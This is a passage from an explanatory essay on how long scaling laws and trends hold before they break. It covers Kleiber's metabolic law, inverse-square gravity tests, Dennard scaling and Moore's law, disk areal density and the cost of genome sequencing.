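The exponents 2/3 and 3/4 differ by only 1/12, but mammals span about six orders of magnitude in mass, so two lines that agree for the smallest mammal differ by a factor of 10^(6/12), or about 3.2, for the largest. *Winter Is Coming*, a study of badgers, gives two formulas that illustrate this, Kleiber's and one with an exponent of 0.68 from a 2003 paper by White and Seymour. The table converts both to kilocalories per day.

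| Animal | Kleiber, exponent 0.75 | White and Seymour, exponent 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-gram mouse | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 70-kilogram mammal | 1,690 | 940 |
| 4,000-kilogram elephant | 35,200 | 14,700 |

A biologist who knew only about mice would have no reason to prefer one formula to the other.

### The network explanation

In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed a derivation of the exact exponent 3/4. They assumed that blood vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that the last branches, the capillaries, are the same size in every mammal, and that evolution has minimized the energy needed to pump blood.

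1. Every capillary delivers energy at the same rate, so an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its number of capillaries, N.
2. For the network to fill a three-dimensional body, the length of the largest vessels has to grow as N^(1/3).
3. Pumping is easiest if the total cross-section of the vessels stays the same at each branching, so the total cross-section is proportional to N.
4. Blood volume is roughly cross-section times length, and so is proportional to N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3).
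5. Blood volume is also proportional to body mass. Mass therefore grows as N^(4/3), and metabolic rate as mass to the power 3/4.

An animal with eight times as many capillaries thus has to be 16 times as heavy, because its blood has further to travel.

The derivation applies best to large animals. Its third step no longer holds in narrow vessels, where friction matters more, and these vessels make up more of the network in a small animal. The theory therefore allowed for some deviation at small masses.

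### A slope that depends on which animals are in the sample

In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz took an exponent of 2/3 as their starting hypothesis, since simple geometry predicts it, and found little in the older data on birds and mammals to justify rejecting it. They also argued that the network derivation does not establish 3/4.

White and Seymour then corrected for factors that could change the line's slope, including body temperature, digestion and shared ancestry. Digestion uses energy, and large grazing animals such as cattle are almost always digesting, so measurements of their energy use "at rest" are too high. This raises the heavy end of the line and makes it look steeper. With the corrections, the exponent was close to 2/3. Savage and colleagues responded by arguing for 3/4, and three further papers concluded that neither value was right.

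In 2010 Kolokotrones and colleagues reported that mammals' metabolic rates, plotted against body mass on logarithmic axes, form a curve that gets steeper as mass increases. A sample made up mostly of small mammals gives a slope near 2/3, and one with more large mammals gives a slope nearer 3/4 or above. Researchers who found 2/3 and those who found 3/4 could therefore both have fitted their lines correctly. The curve remained even with body temperature accounted for, and the network model as published could not reproduce it.

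Painter had already found the same curvature in two collections, of 391 and 619 species. He explained it by adding up tissues that scale differently with body mass. Muscle grows roughly in proportion to body mass, while the brain, the skin and the lining of the gut do not. A sum of two power laws with different exponents always bends upwards on logarithmic axes, because the steeper one makes up a growing share of the total. Any quantity with several components can therefore bend like this, even if each component follows a perfect power law.

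The theories have meanwhile become more flexible. *An explanation of the relationship between mass, metabolic rate and characteristic length* lists later network theories that allow any exponent from 2/3 to 3/4, and another theory that allows any from 2/3 to 1. Such theories are hard to refute and of little use for predicting the next value.

### From mammals to microbes

Biologists have also extended Kleiber's line to all forms of life. *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems* (2021) shows metabolic data covering 22 orders of magnitude, but with a separate line for each group of organisms.

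A single 3/4 power law relating energy use to body mass would fit animals poorly. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, animals span about 11 orders of magnitude in mass, yet the energy most of them use per gram varies by a factor of only about 30. If one 3/4 law held for all animals, energy use per gram would scale as mass to the power −1/4 and vary by a factor of 10^(11/4), or about 560.

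DeLong and colleagues found in 2010 that the exponent changes between the major groups of organisms. *Life's Energy and Information* describes the data as showing that energy use per gram rises with size among bacteria, stays fairly level among larger single-celled organisms and falls among animals. The exponent for the whole organism's energy use is therefore above 1 for bacteria, about 1 for larger single-celled organisms and below 1 for animals. The figure for bacteria is somewhat uncertain because experimenters usually measure the metabolism of a gram of bacteria without measuring the cells. The cell sizes come from other studies, and errors in them distort the exponent.

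Still, a change of slope is hardly surprising here. Bacteria have no blood vessels and don't keep themselves warm, so the arguments from blood vessels and heat loss don't apply to them.

The general pattern that metabolic rate rises more slowly than mass has held up in animals. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* concludes that a slope of 3/4 is not universal but may be reasonably accurate for larger mammals. *Metabolic Scaling in Birds and Mammals* finds no single principle that covers all vertebrates, and reports slopes above 3/4 for fish, amphibians and reptiles. According to *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, many biologists now think evolution and circumstances can change the slope. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* describes the relation, after some ninety years of work on Kleiber's law,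 as well characterized but "arguably, never explained".

### Gravity, the law that held

Newton's law of gravity is also a power law, because the force between two masses is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The exponent follows from geometry. If the pull of a mass spreads evenly in all directions, at distance r it covers a sphere with an area proportional to r², so the force at any point falls as 1/r². With n extra spatial dimensions, it would fall as 1/r^(2+n).

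In 1998 theorists gave other physicists a specific distance at which to look for a break in Newton's law of gravity. They suggested that space might have extra dimensions, curled up too small for anyone to have noticed. At distances shorter than the size of these dimensions, gravity would be much stronger than Newton's law predicts. For two extra dimensions, the suggested size was about a tenth of a millimetre, and nobody had yet tested gravity well at such short distances.

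*New Test of the Gravitational 1/r^2 Law* (Lee, Adelberger and colleagues, 2020) tested Newton's law at short distances with two thin platinum disks about 5 centimetres across, each cut with a pattern of holes. One disk hung from a fibre while the other rotated close to it. As the holes passed one another, the changing gravitational pull twisted the hanging disk. A metal foil between the disks blocked electrical forces. Newton's law fitted the data very well at gaps from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres, which is narrower than many human hairs. Any additional force as strong as gravity would have to fade over less than 38.6 micrometres.

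*Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, a 2026 review by Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, still gives 52 micrometres as the smallest gap in this kind of experiment. Other experiments have worked at much shorter distances, where electrical and quantum effects swamp gravity, and their results rule out only much stronger forces. In atoms, for instance, an extra force could be 10³⁰ times as strong as gravity and still go undetected. Particle collisions give a tighter limit for the case of two extra dimensions, where any break in the law would have to lie below about 4 micrometres.

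Some reported violations of Newton's law of gravity have also been false alarms. *Review of short-range gravity experiments in the LHC era* (2014) traces many of the modern tests to Long's 1976 claim to have measured a violation. The later experiments all agreed with Newton's law.

The range from 52 micrometres to the orbit of Neptune covers about 17 orders of magnitude. The evidence is thinner beyond the solar system. Galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter can explain, and while most physicists infer that they contain unseen matter, a minority would rather change the law of gravity. Gallardo, Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope*, tested the law at 30 to 230 megaparsecs, or roughly 100 to 750 million light years, using tiny shifts in the temperature of the oldest light in the universe to estimate how fast clusters of galaxies fall towards each other.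 The exponent was 2.1 ± 0.3, which agrees with Newton's value of 2 and excludes the best-known alternative, in which the force falls as 1/r at large distances.

This does not show that a single line holds across all distances. Moffat (2026), in *STVG-MOG Cluster Dynamics and the Cosmological 1/r^2 Force Law*, points out that a theory in which gravity changes at around 5 megaparsecs fits the same data, because the force returns to an inverse-square law above that distance. The test does not fix the overall strength of the force, so a line with the same slope at a different height would also pass.

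Newton's law of gravity fails where gravity is very strong, and there it needs corrections from general relativity. The first sign of this was a small drift in the orbit of Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun. The failure comes from the strength of gravity rather than from distance, so someone who had tested the law only at ever longer and shorter distances could have missed it.

### Does an explanation make a law last?

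The table lists a verdict for each law. Kleiber's law has two rows because its claims about mammals and about all life failed in different ways.

| Law | Range | Verdict | Was the limit foreseeable from the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall-Petch | About 5 orders of magnitude in grain size, from 1 millimetre to 10–15 nanometres | Ended at a limit of range | Yes, to within a factor of a few |
| Kleiber, mammals | About 6 in body mass | Never fitted well as a single straight line | Partly: the theory allowed deviations in small animals, but not the curve that appeared |
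| Kleiber, all life | About 22 in body mass | Changed slope | Yes: single cells have no blood vessels |
| Inverse-square gravity | About 17 in distance | Held over the tested range | No limit found; the one suggested at 0.1 millimetres has not appeared |

The ranges in the first three rows are wider than a single study would typically give, because they pool many studies. A single Hall-Petch data set usually covers much less. One on stainless steel, for example, runs from 3.1 to 104 micrometres, about one and a half orders of magnitude. A wide range also doesn't guarantee that a claim will hold, since the claim with the widest range is one of those that failed.

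Three laws are too few to show that laws derived from a mechanism last longer than laws fitted to data, particularly when one of the three was included because it held. The cases also don't divide neatly into those two kinds. Hall and Petch had the pile-up theory from the start, Kleiber's law acquired a derivation 65 years after the data, and Newton worked out the inverse square law largely from the observed motions of the planets.

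The quality of the explanation seems to matter more than whether there is one. Geometry fixes gravity's exponent at exactly 2, a value that experiments could easily have disproved. The pile-up theory gives an exponent that the data can barely distinguish from its rival, and a value of k that is often too small. The theories of metabolism have come to permit almost any slope that biologists have measured in animals, and an explanation adjusted to fit a line adds little evidence for that line.

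Even a doubtful explanation can help to locate a break, though. The pile-up theory may be wrong about the exponent, but it correctly implies that dislocations must stop controlling a metal's strength once the grains are small enough. The Hall-Petch law ended where boundary sliding took over from dislocations, and Kleiber's slope changed between organisms that supply their cells in different ways. Since both laws broke where one mechanism replaced another, a forecaster can ask what process produces any other straight line and at what scale a different process would take over. The answer is usually imprecise, and it can point to a break that isn't there, as it did in the search for extra dimensions.

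## Transistors: Dennard scaling and Moore's law

Dennard scaling was derived from physics, yet it failed before Moore's law, collapsing in the mid-2000s. It is a set of rules for how a transistor's speed and power use change as it shrinks. Moore's law is a trend in the number of transistors on a chip, which people noticed before anyone had a theory of it.

### Dennard's rules

A transistor is a switch. In the common type, a thin insulating layer separates a part called the gate from a short channel of silicon beneath it. The transistor turns on, letting current flow through the channel, when the voltage on the gate passes a level called the threshold voltage.

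Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink this switch while keeping it working. Their method divides the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor κ. It also multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. Since voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field stays the same, and charges cross the shorter channel at the same speed as before.

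| Quantity | Multiplied by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching time | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit area | κ² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

The lower rows follow from the upper ones. Capacitance, the charge a gate holds per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness, so it scales by a factor of (1/κ²)/(1/κ) = 1/κ. Switching time is the charge to be moved (capacitance times voltage) divided by the current, which also gives 1/κ. Power is voltage times current, which gives 1/κ². Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so the power per square centimetre doesn't change.

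A κ of 1.4 corresponds to roughly one generation of manufacturing. A hypothetical chip with 100 million transistors might run at 2 gigahertz (GHz) and give off 50 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size would have 196 million transistors, run at 2.8 GHz and still give off 50 watts. Each switching event would use 0.51 × 0.71, or 36 per cent, of the energy it used before.

These rules are power laws in κ, with exponents fixed by the physics. Dennard and colleagues tested them with κ = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 micrometres to 1. The small transistor's current-voltage curves closely matched the large one's once the large one's currents and voltages were divided by five, although charges moved about 10 per cent less easily in the small transistor's more heavily doped silicon.

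### Why the voltage stopped falling

The same 1974 paper describes the exception that eventually ended the scaling. Below the threshold voltage, current falls off exponentially instead of stopping, and the steepness of the falloff depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor. Dennard and colleagues considered dividing the temperature by κ as well. For κ = 1.4, that would mean cooling a chip from room temperature to about −60 °C, and the current would no longer follow its scaling rule. For ordinary conditions, they wrote, "one must accept the fact" that the falloff does not scale.

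Lowering the threshold therefore makes a switched-off transistor leak exponentially more. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, took a threshold of 450 millivolts (mV) as typical of Intel's technology at the time, and assumed that each 100 mV reduction multiplies leakage by ten in a hot chip. Dennard's rule with κ = 1.4 would lower that threshold to 321 mV in the first generation and 230 mV in the second. Leakage would rise 19-fold and then another 8-fold, or about 160-fold in all. Borkar expected designers to lower the threshold more gently, by 15 per cent per generation, but still projected a fivefold rise in leakage each time.

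Designers couldn't avoid this by cutting the supply voltage and leaving the threshold voltage alone, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. In *MOS Scaling*, a 1998 Intel paper, Thompson, Packan and Bohr give a rule of thumb that the supply should be at least four times the threshold. They also show that lowering the threshold by 50, 100 and 150 mV shortened a circuit's delay by only 8, 15 and 23 per cent, but multiplied leakage by 4, 18 and 75.

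For years the added leakage mattered little, since leakage had started from almost nothing. Standby power was about 0.01 per cent of active power in Intel's 1-micrometre chips and was heading for 10 per cent at 0.1 micrometres. Lowering both voltages saves energy until the extra leakage cancels the saving in switching energy. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, puts that optimum at leakage of about 30 per cent of active power. *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003) gives a later stopping point, where leakage is half of total power. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because energy use changes little near the optimum. Horowitz and colleagues note that it changes by less than 10 per cent as leakage rises from 20 per cent of active power to 100 per cent, where leakage is half of total power.

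*A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reports that high-performance chips had reached this point in the 90-nanometre generation, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts. The paper also adapts the 1974 rules to a constant voltage. If speed still rises by a factor of κ, power per transistor stays the same while density rises by κ², so with κ = 1.4 the heat from each square centimetre doubles every generation. If clock speed is frozen and the transistors switch as often as before, power per area still rises by a factor of κ, or 40 per cent, each generation.

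### What real chips did

Commercial processors never followed Dennard scaling very closely, even before about 2005, when it is usually said to have broken.

Chip makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, partly so that new chips would work with old equipment. Horowitz and colleagues find that voltage then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation, after which it hardly fell at all. *CPU DB* (2012), which describes a Stanford group's database of 790 processors, reports a slower decline over the same generations, roughly with the square root of feature size. Dennard and colleagues also found a square-root relationship, over a longer period. When features shrink to a quarter of their size, voltage falls to a quarter by the first account but only to half by the second.

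According to Borkar, clock speed doubled every generation, while scaling theory predicted a rise of only 43 per cent. Designers gained extra speed by splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps, from two in Intel's 80386 of 1985 to more than 30 in a late version of the Pentium 4. *CPU DB* estimates that without such changes, processors would have run at only about 500 megahertz (MHz) in 2012.

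The database lets us test Dennard's rules together. Power density, or power per area, is proportional to capacitance per area times voltage squared times frequency. From the 80386 to a Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller. Under Dennard's rules, capacitance per area and frequency would each have risen 16-fold and voltage would have fallen 16-fold, leaving power density unchanged (16 × 16/16² = 1). But frequency rose about 200-fold and voltage fell only about fourfold, which would have raised power density about 200-fold (16 × 200/4² = 200). Measured power density rose about 32-fold, because designers also reduced waste, for example by switching off the clock signal to idle circuits. So constant power density, the most famous of Dennard's results, was never a good description of commercial processors.

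Dennard scaling did describe what shrinking transistors could achieve on its own. The industry used those gains to make chips faster, and they ran out when the voltage stopped falling. The first single-chip microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* reports that the clock speed of Intel's PC chips rose from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a factor of 760, or 30 per cent a year for 25 years. The growth then stopped. In May 2004 Intel acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", as the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reported. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that Intel dropped a planned successor to the Pentium 4 to bring forward chips with two processor cores. In October it also cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4.

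Anyone who had extended that 25-year line would have expected about 1,300 GHz in 2026. The fastest desktop processors reach roughly 6.

### What engineers had written beforehand

Few breaks have come with as much warning, which appeared both in the 1974 paper and in *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* (Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, 1995). The 1995 paper gave a ten-year guide to shrinking transistors that ended below 0.1 micrometres at 1 volt, close to where supply voltage later stalled. It warned that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would substantially raise standby power.

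Thompson and colleagues were more specific in 1998. They put the limit of conventional transistors at the 0.13-micrometre generation, which they expected in production in 2002, and wrote that performance trends would not continue past 0.13 to 0.10 micrometres "by using traditional scaling methods". They predicted very well when the old method would run out, but their limit on transistor size held only until people found new methods. Their table of limits puts the shortest gate at 0.10 micrometres (100 nanometres), whereas by 2006 Dennard and colleagues were measuring transistors with 35-nanometre gates.

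Borkar extended the trends of 1999 to show that they could not all continue. On those trends, a processor would draw 2,000 watts by 2010 if voltage kept falling and about 10,000 watts if it didn't. Chips made with 0.6-micrometre technology already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. He proposed limiting the size of the chip and continuing to lower the voltage, and wrote that better cooling would become more critical. He didn't predict that clock speed would stop rising.

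Engineers at IBM and Intel knew the mechanism behind the limit 30 years ahead and its approximate date at least six years ahead, but they couldn't tell which of several linked trends would break. Power, speed, voltage and chip size could not all keep following their trends, and the choice of which to give up was partly commercial. Although Intel knew about the limit, it kept planning faster Pentiums until the year it reached that limit.

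### Moore's law and its revisions

Moore's original claim was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that number at about 50 and saw it doubling every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so 65,000 implies a starting point of about 64 rather than 50.

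Moore also briefly discussed heat. He wrote that shrinking a circuit makes it possible to run it faster for the same power per unit area, which is the core of the result Dennard published nine years later.

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, and his forecast had come true. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke the growth in complexity since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. The area of the largest chips had grown 20-fold, and finer lines had made room for 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called cleverness, mostly packing components closer together and wasting less of the surface.

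Moore saw no reason for the first two to slow down. But the latest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and he thought cleverness could add another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

Moore's factor of 65,000 is 16 doublings in 16 years. Chip area accounted for 4.3 of them, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.7. Without cleverness, there would have been 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. When Moore revised the doubling time to two years, he was forecasting a break from the components of the trend, before total growth had slowed.

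The new slope lasted far longer than the old one. Jani (2021), in *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, compares the 2,300 transistors of the 4004 with the 54 billion of Nvidia's A100, a graphics and AI chip released in 2020. Doubling every two years from 2,300 in 1971 gives 55 billion in 2020. The match is a little lucky, since the A100 was an unusually large chip, but even a twofold error would be small after a 20-million-fold rise.

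The pace of transistor scaling has changed over time. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes new generations arriving about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and every two years later on. By 2023, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, put the doubling time for transistors at about three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law*. Over a decade, doubling every three years instead of every two reduces total growth from a factor of 32 to a factor of about 10.

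### Count, density, cost and speed

Whether Moore's law has broken depends on which measure is used. In 1965 Moore plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was instead plotting the number on the most complex chips for sale, which is easier to look up and is what most people now mean by the law.

Some processors now combine several pieces of silicon in one package, so the growth in transistor counts depends on whether one counts by the package or by the piece. The highest count in Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* belongs to AMD's Epyc processor, whose 19 billion transistors matched the trend in 2018 but were spread over four pieces. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two pieces. Transistors per package rose from 54 billion to 208 billion in the four years to 2024, still doubling every two years, while transistors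 per piece rose from 54 billion to 104 billion, doubling in a little over four. Moore allowed for this in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller parts, packaged separately, but transistors per package is a different quantity from the one on his chart.

Density is a stricter test than transistor count because using a bigger chip or adding a second one doesn't raise it. *CPU DB* reports that in the 25 years after the 80386, smaller features cut a transistor's area by a factor of almost 4,000, halving it about every two years, while transistor counts rose 16,000-fold. Larger chips account for part of the difference. The database also shows an early sign of trouble that can't be seen from feature sizes alone. Relative to the square of the smallest feature size, the average transistor became four times more compact between 1985 and 2005, then lost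 about half of that gain after 2005.

Growth in transistor density has slowed considerably in recent years. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It says the process fits about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area than the previous one, for a typical mix of circuits. One generation of Dennard scaling would have increased density by 96 per cent. The "2-nanometre" label is a product name and no longer refers to the length of a gate.

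Cost per transistor is the measure closest to what Moore meant in 1965, but it has the worst public data. By 1975 the cost of an electronic function had fallen several thousand-fold. Today, if the share of working chips stays the same, a 15 per cent gain in density lowers the cost per transistor only when the price of a finished silicon wafer rises by less than 15 per cent. Manufacturers don't publish those prices.

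| Measure | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Up 30 per cent a year from 1979 to 2004, then nearly flat | Ended at a limit of range |
| Transistors per product | Doubled yearly until 1975, then about every two years | Changed slope; in recent years partly survived through a new measure |
| Transistors per area | Doubled about every two years for decades, with much smaller gains lately | Changed slope |
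| Cost per transistor | Fell for decades; recent prices are not public | Probably changed slope |

Single-processor performance falls between these rows. It kept improving after clock speeds stalled because designers got processors to do more work per clock cycle, but some of the measured improvement was an artifact of the tests. For example, *CPU DB* reports that the score on one standard test program rose 18-fold on the same hardware, only because the compiler, which translates programs for the machine, had been improved to optimize the test's main loop.

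### More transistors without more speed

Transistor counts kept doubling for well over a decade after voltage stopped falling, so Dennard scaling can't have been strictly necessary for Moore's law. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that it was, because without it the heat from decades of added transistors would have melted the chips. This is right for chips that run ever faster, since heat limits how much switching a chip can do per second. Once designers stopped raising the clock speed, they could keep adding transistors as long as each used less energy or sat idle more often.

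Chipmakers used the extra transistors mainly to put several cores on a chip. According to a rule of thumb that *CPU DB* finds fits its data well, the performance of a single processor grows with the square root of its complexity. Quadrupling the transistors in one core therefore makes it about twice as fast, while using the same transistors to make four copies of the old core lets the chip do four times as much work, provided the work can be divided.

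Cores also use less energy when they run slowly, because switching energy is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage and a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. If a core at half speed needs only 70 per cent of the voltage, two such cores can do the work of one full-speed core using about half the power. Dennard and colleagues estimated in 2006 that two more generations could fit four times as many processors on a chip, each 32 per cent faster, with no increase in total power, if the voltage fell slightly and manufacturers could make transistors uniform enough.

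Chips built for one kind of task save more energy. A general processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions, and a circuit that does only one calculation can skip most of that work. Horowitz and colleagues write that reformulating a problem or its algorithm, sometimes with specialized hardware, can change the power a task needs by orders of magnitude. They add that such gains require knowledge of the particular task, so no general tool provides them.

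How much extra cores help depends on the program. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even unlimited cores can't make it more than ten times faster. Graphics and neural network training consist mostly of many similar calculations that can run side by side, so the end of rising clock speeds affected them much less.

A chip's computing power is roughly the number of transistors multiplied by how often they switch and by the useful work per switch. A forecaster in 2004 who equated computing power with clock speed would have been badly wrong. Extrapolating total computing power for divisible work would have been much more accurate, because when clock speed stalled, engineers had a strong reason to improve the other two factors. This favours forecasting the total when the factors can substitute for one another. The individual factors still matter, as Moore's 1975 revision shows, and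 substitutes also run out. The savings that kept the Pentium 4's heat below what scaling rules implied reached about a factor of eight, and *CPU DB* found in 2012 that they had stopped growing.

### Did the industry keep the law alive by planning to it?

One popular explanation for why Moore's law lasted so long is that the industry came to use it as a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software from dozens of companies, and none of these is worth much until the others are ready. A shared date helps the companies finish at the same time. Each chip maker also fears falling behind, because it assumes its rivals will meet the date, so it keeps up even though this takes ever more research effort.

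The American industry association began publishing joint roadmaps in the early 1990s, and an international version followed. Thompson and colleagues reproduce part of the roadmap current in 1998. It lists the feature size and required insulator thickness for each generation up to 2012, and it indicates that a new insulating material would have to replace silicon dioxide between 2002 and 2005. Electrons tunnel through silicon dioxide thinner than about 1.6 nanometres. Intel brought a replacement to market in 2007, a couple of years late, but the roadmap is still a very good example of a published plan directing work at a known obstacle.

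Still, the doubling was some three decades old when the first roadmap appeared, so planning can't explain its start. In Moore's own revision, too, the plan followed the technology. He changed the slope because he had found that a source of progress was nearly used up, and nobody proposed trying harder to meet the old target.

The best evidence against a strong version of the theory is that the industry had other goals besides density and missed them. In 1999, Borkar listed three goals for each generation: 43 per cent more speed, twice the density and about 65 per cent less energy per switching event. The same companies pursued all three, with the same suppliers and under the same competitive pressure. Within six years they were no longer meeting the speed goal and were falling short on energy, but they were still meeting the density goal. The 1999 edition of the industry's roadmap had warned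 that unsolved problems at around 100 nanometres could block progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved that date up to as early as 2003.

The international roadmap published its last edition in 2016, when only a handful of companies still made the most advanced chips. The end of the roadmap can't confidently be blamed for the slowdown in density, because Intel's next generation was already late. Coordination probably made the trend smoother, and may have made it faster when several technical options existed and the difficulty was getting everyone ready at the same time. It could speed up the introduction of a new insulator, for example, but could not change how leakage depends on temperature.

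## Disk storage, gene sequencing and drug discovery

Disk storage, gene sequencing and drug discovery have all followed exponential trends over time that people often compare with Moore's law. All three trends broke between 2008 and about 2010. Growth in disk storage, described by Kryder's law, slowed. The cost of gene sequencing suddenly began to fall much faster, before that decline slowed too. The productivity of drug research had been falling, a trend called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Drug research kept getting more expensive after the break, but probably less quickly.

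### Disks: from 40 per cent a year to 5

Progress in disks is usually measured by areal density, the number of bits per square inch of surface. Around 1990 it was about 100 million. *Kryder's Law*, the 2005 Scientific American article that gave the trend its name, reports that Seagate began shipping drives with 110 billion that year. That is growth of about 60 per cent a year since 1990.

Disk density has not grown at a constant rate over the longer term. Growth was unusually fast from 1997 to 2002. *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* (Hayes, 2016) found that density had since fallen three orders of magnitude short of that trend and was growing at about the same pace as in the 1970s and 1980s.

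*Future Storage Landscape*, an IBM presentation (Fontana, 2012), gives 40 per cent a year as the normal growth in disk density until 2010. It lists densities of 380 gigabits (billions of bits) per square inch for 2008, 530 for 2009, 635 for 2010 and 750 for 2011, so annual growth fell from 39 per cent in 2009 to about 20 per cent in 2010. By 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth*, density had been stuck at around 1,100 for several years, which works out to growth of 5 per cent a year since 2010. If growth had continued at 40 per cent, density in 2021 would have been 23 times higher.

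Drive capacity still rose from 10 to 20 terabytes between 2016 and 2021, partly because manufacturers fitted more disks into each drive. Each extra disk costs money, so adding disks lowers the price per byte much less than increasing density does.

*The medium term prospects for long term* (DSHR blog, 2016) describes thirty years in which the cost of a byte on disk fell by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If storage costs fall by 35 per cent a year, keeping data for ever costs only 1/0.35, or 2.9, times as much as keeping it for the first year. If they fall by 10 per cent a year, it costs ten times as much as the first year. *Kryder's law of ever cheaper storage disproven* (The Register, 2014) quotes the storage specialist David Rosenthal, who said people had come to assume that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it for ever. The article puts disk prices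 at about seven times what the pre-2010 trend implied. Floods in Thailand almost doubled prices for a while in 2011, but the slowdown had begun the year before.

### Why the bits could not keep shrinking

A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains that all point the same way. The edge of the patch follows the outlines of the grains, so a patch of only a few grains has a ragged edge and gives a noisy signal. Manufacturers therefore have to shrink the grains to shrink the patches.

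The trouble is that heat can reverse a small grain. The average time before this happens is roughly

t = t₀·e^(KV/kT),

where V is the grain's volume, K is how strongly its material resists reversal, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and t₀ is about a nanosecond. If KV is 60 times kT, a grain keeps its direction for about 3.6 billion years. In a grain of half the volume, KV is only 30 times kT, and the grain lasts about three hours.

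A material with a higher K would make small grains stable again. But the magnetic field needed to write a bit rises with K, and write heads were already close to the strongest field that known materials can produce. Designers could therefore make grains that were any two of small, stable and writable, but not all three.

Magnetic tape provides a check on this explanation. Tape works on the same principle as disk, but in 2011 disk held about 600 times as many bits per square inch, so tape was far from the limit. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn report in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* that tape density kept growing by about 25 per cent a year with no sign of slowing, while growth in disk density had dropped to 14 per cent.

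Heat-assisted recording gets around the conflict by briefly lowering K. A laser in the write head heats a tiny spot of a high-K material to several hundred degrees, which makes it easy to magnetize until it cools. In 2014 the industry was counting on new recording methods like this one. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes a plan for 30 per cent growth a year, reaching 10,000 gigabits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives in 2025.

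In January 2025 Seagate announced a heat-assisted drive that holds 36 terabytes on ten disks, or 3.6 terabytes per disk, compared with 2 in its 20-terabyte drive of 2021. If density rose in proportion, it grew about 16 per cent a year and reached about 2,000 gigabits per square inch, a fifth of the planned figure. Heat-assisted recording has ended the stagnation, but density is still growing more slowly than it did under the old trend.

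### Sequencing: a thousandfold fall in four years

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing DNA, including a whole human genome, at the centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, the series runs from September 2001 to May 2022. It divides into three periods.

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost at end | Average fall per year |
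|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 22% |

In the first period the centres used Sanger sequencing. This method makes copies of a stretch of DNA that stop at every possible length, sorts them by length in a thin tube, and reads a coloured label at the end of each copy. Each tube handles one stretch at a time, and a typical machine had 96 tubes. The newer methods read millions of DNA fragments at once, using the same camera and chemicals for all of them. They fix the fragments to a surface, add one chemical letter at a time, and photograph the whole surface after each step.

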